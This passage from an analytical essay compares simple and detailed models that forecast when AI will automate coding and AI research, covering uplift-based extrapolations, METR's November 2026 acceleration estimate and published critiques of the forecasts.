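| Measure of AI progress | time horizon | software efficiency and computing power |
| Trend in capability | time horizon can grow faster and faster | no separate acceleration |
| Full automation of coding | possible, because the curve levels off at 105% | never quite reached |
| Research taste | a separate skill with about six parameters | not modeled separately |
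| Using more of one kind of work to make up for another | slightly possible | impossible |
| Tasks that AI has taken over | can still hold up research | never hold up research |
| Labor and computing power | each limits the other | more of either always helps |

Kwa describes three of the omissions as deliberately conservative: full automation, faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, and substitution between tasks. The larger model allows only weak substitution, with ρ at −2, but even this would give a labor speedup of 1/(1 − f)^1.5 if AI labor were unlimited on automated tasks. That is 32 instead of 10 at 90% automation, and 1,000 instead of 100 at 99%. The actual difference is smaller because AI labor is limited in the larger model.

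The treatment of computing power, by contrast, favors earlier dates. In Kwa's first equation, unlimited computing power gives unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland found this implausible. Kwa replied that unlimited computing power might let developers find algorithms in months that would otherwise take billions of years, and that the balance between labor and computing power changes too little in the relevant period to affect the results much. He presents this as the only difference that favors earlier dates, but the assumption that automated tasks never hold up research should favor them too.

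The largest loss in METR's eight-parameter model is the forecast of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, superhuman research taste can keep accelerating progress after AI has taken over coding. Kwa leaves this effect out, so he limits his claims to timelines. He adds that takeoff could be faster than his equations imply if superhuman taste proves very valuable.

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is a fair description of the comparison, but his model doesn't independently confirm those results. He started from the larger model, copied the general shape of its computing power forecast after 2030, and took his ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. If the AI Futures Project overestimated future computing power, his dates would be too early for the same reason. He also couldn't test his equations on the past, because AI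 had automated very little research before 2025.

### Coding uplift takes the place of time horizons

The AI Futures Project now publishes updates roughly every quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its method in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about the shape of the trend can lead to vastly different dates. Kwa had made much the same criticism in February.

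Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo had wanted to use it in December but lacked the data. The website now opens with this version and offers time horizons and company revenue as alternatives. The group also published a model with just three parameters that gives similar results:

Months left = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

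Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift from an automated coder, and D is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. If today's uplift were 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic employees reported in a survey and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be spring 2027.

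These alternatives are about three years apart, compared with 21 years for Kwa's example. Part of the improvement comes from assuming that the doubling time stays constant, but uplift is also easier to interpret. Developers can reasonably argue about whether a 20-fold speedup means AI could replace all of a company's coders, while it is much harder to say what a 125-year time horizon would mean in practice.

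The full model's three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the three-parameter model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

The August update also corrected a shortcut in how the code estimated the current rate of progress. The code had used a simulation in which people did all the research, because that was easier to compute. As AI's help became significant, this made the model predict the automated coder too early. A choice made for easier computation had therefore affected the forecast, even though the model was written in a flexible programming language. The update also added the time it takes to retrain AI with better methods, which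 made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Running the same equations showed the model's authors which inputs they disagreed about, but it did not resolve their disagreement either. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI that outperforms top experts were no closer than before, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### The forecast after November 2026

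In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The group looked for an explanation in its parameters and equations but reached no firm conclusion.

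They responded partly by filtering the simulation, which means keeping only the runs that match the new estimate. They also made several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Median or predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
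| Trend in the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

Filtering is easy with a Monte Carlo model, but with Kokotajlo's inputs fewer than 4% of runs would remain, all with unusual combinations of values. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because an equation is wrong, those runs match the data for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to 2027. The result also depends on a single estimate with a wide range. Adding a second condition, that AI's effect was 1.2-fold in May, made the predicted date later.

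As of this update, all the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the AI 2027 forecast against titotal, agrees that timelines have shortened, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

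In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts the underlying trend. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to applying benchmark time horizons to real research, but a weaker one to the current model, which relies mainly on uplift.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges two steps. The model treats going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field as more of the same research, but other fields may require data that is slow to collect. METR's evidence from inside an AI company can't settle this, and the AI Futures Project had called this part of the model very rough. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic has probably increased its computing power for experiments faster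 than before, since more productive researchers can make use of it. Doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

### Detail against ease of checking

The argument for the larger model is that omitting a factor can change the forecast substantially. Diminishing returns and computing power for experiments account for a good part of the five-year delay, and a short model written before anyone had noticed them would probably have omitted both. Kwa could include them in two equations because others had already found that they mattered. The larger model also makes specific criticisms possible, such as Tadepalli's point about other fields, which Kwa's equations don't cover. Kwa himself called the larger model's detail admirable and somewhat necessary.

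The case for the short model is that a reader can check all of it. The hand calculation above takes an hour or two, whereas Kwa had to talk to the developers of the 33-parameter model to understand it. The larger model's extra detail also didn't prevent it from giving a smaller speedup from AI than METR later estimated. The short model's result was also too low, since at the midpoints of Kwa's ranges AI makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast in November 2026. The two models had agreed earlier, but that was weak evidence that they were right, because they shared an error.

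The short model makes it easier to see what the new estimate would require. With Kwa's midpoint values, AI makes software progress 1.7 times as fast only if it speeds up labor about 12-fold, which means doing 92% of research tasks. With the highest α he allows, a 4.6-fold speedup and 78% of tasks are enough. The estimate therefore depends on whether researchers at Anthropic get that much help from AI.

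Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold speedup in informal polls in October. Tadepalli finds even sevenfold implausible. Under the square-root rule, making each researcher seven times as fast would be as useful as having about 50 times as many, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI. That is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much labor, which makes software progress only 1.1 times as fast in Kwa's equations. But the survey compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it understates the total effect of AI.
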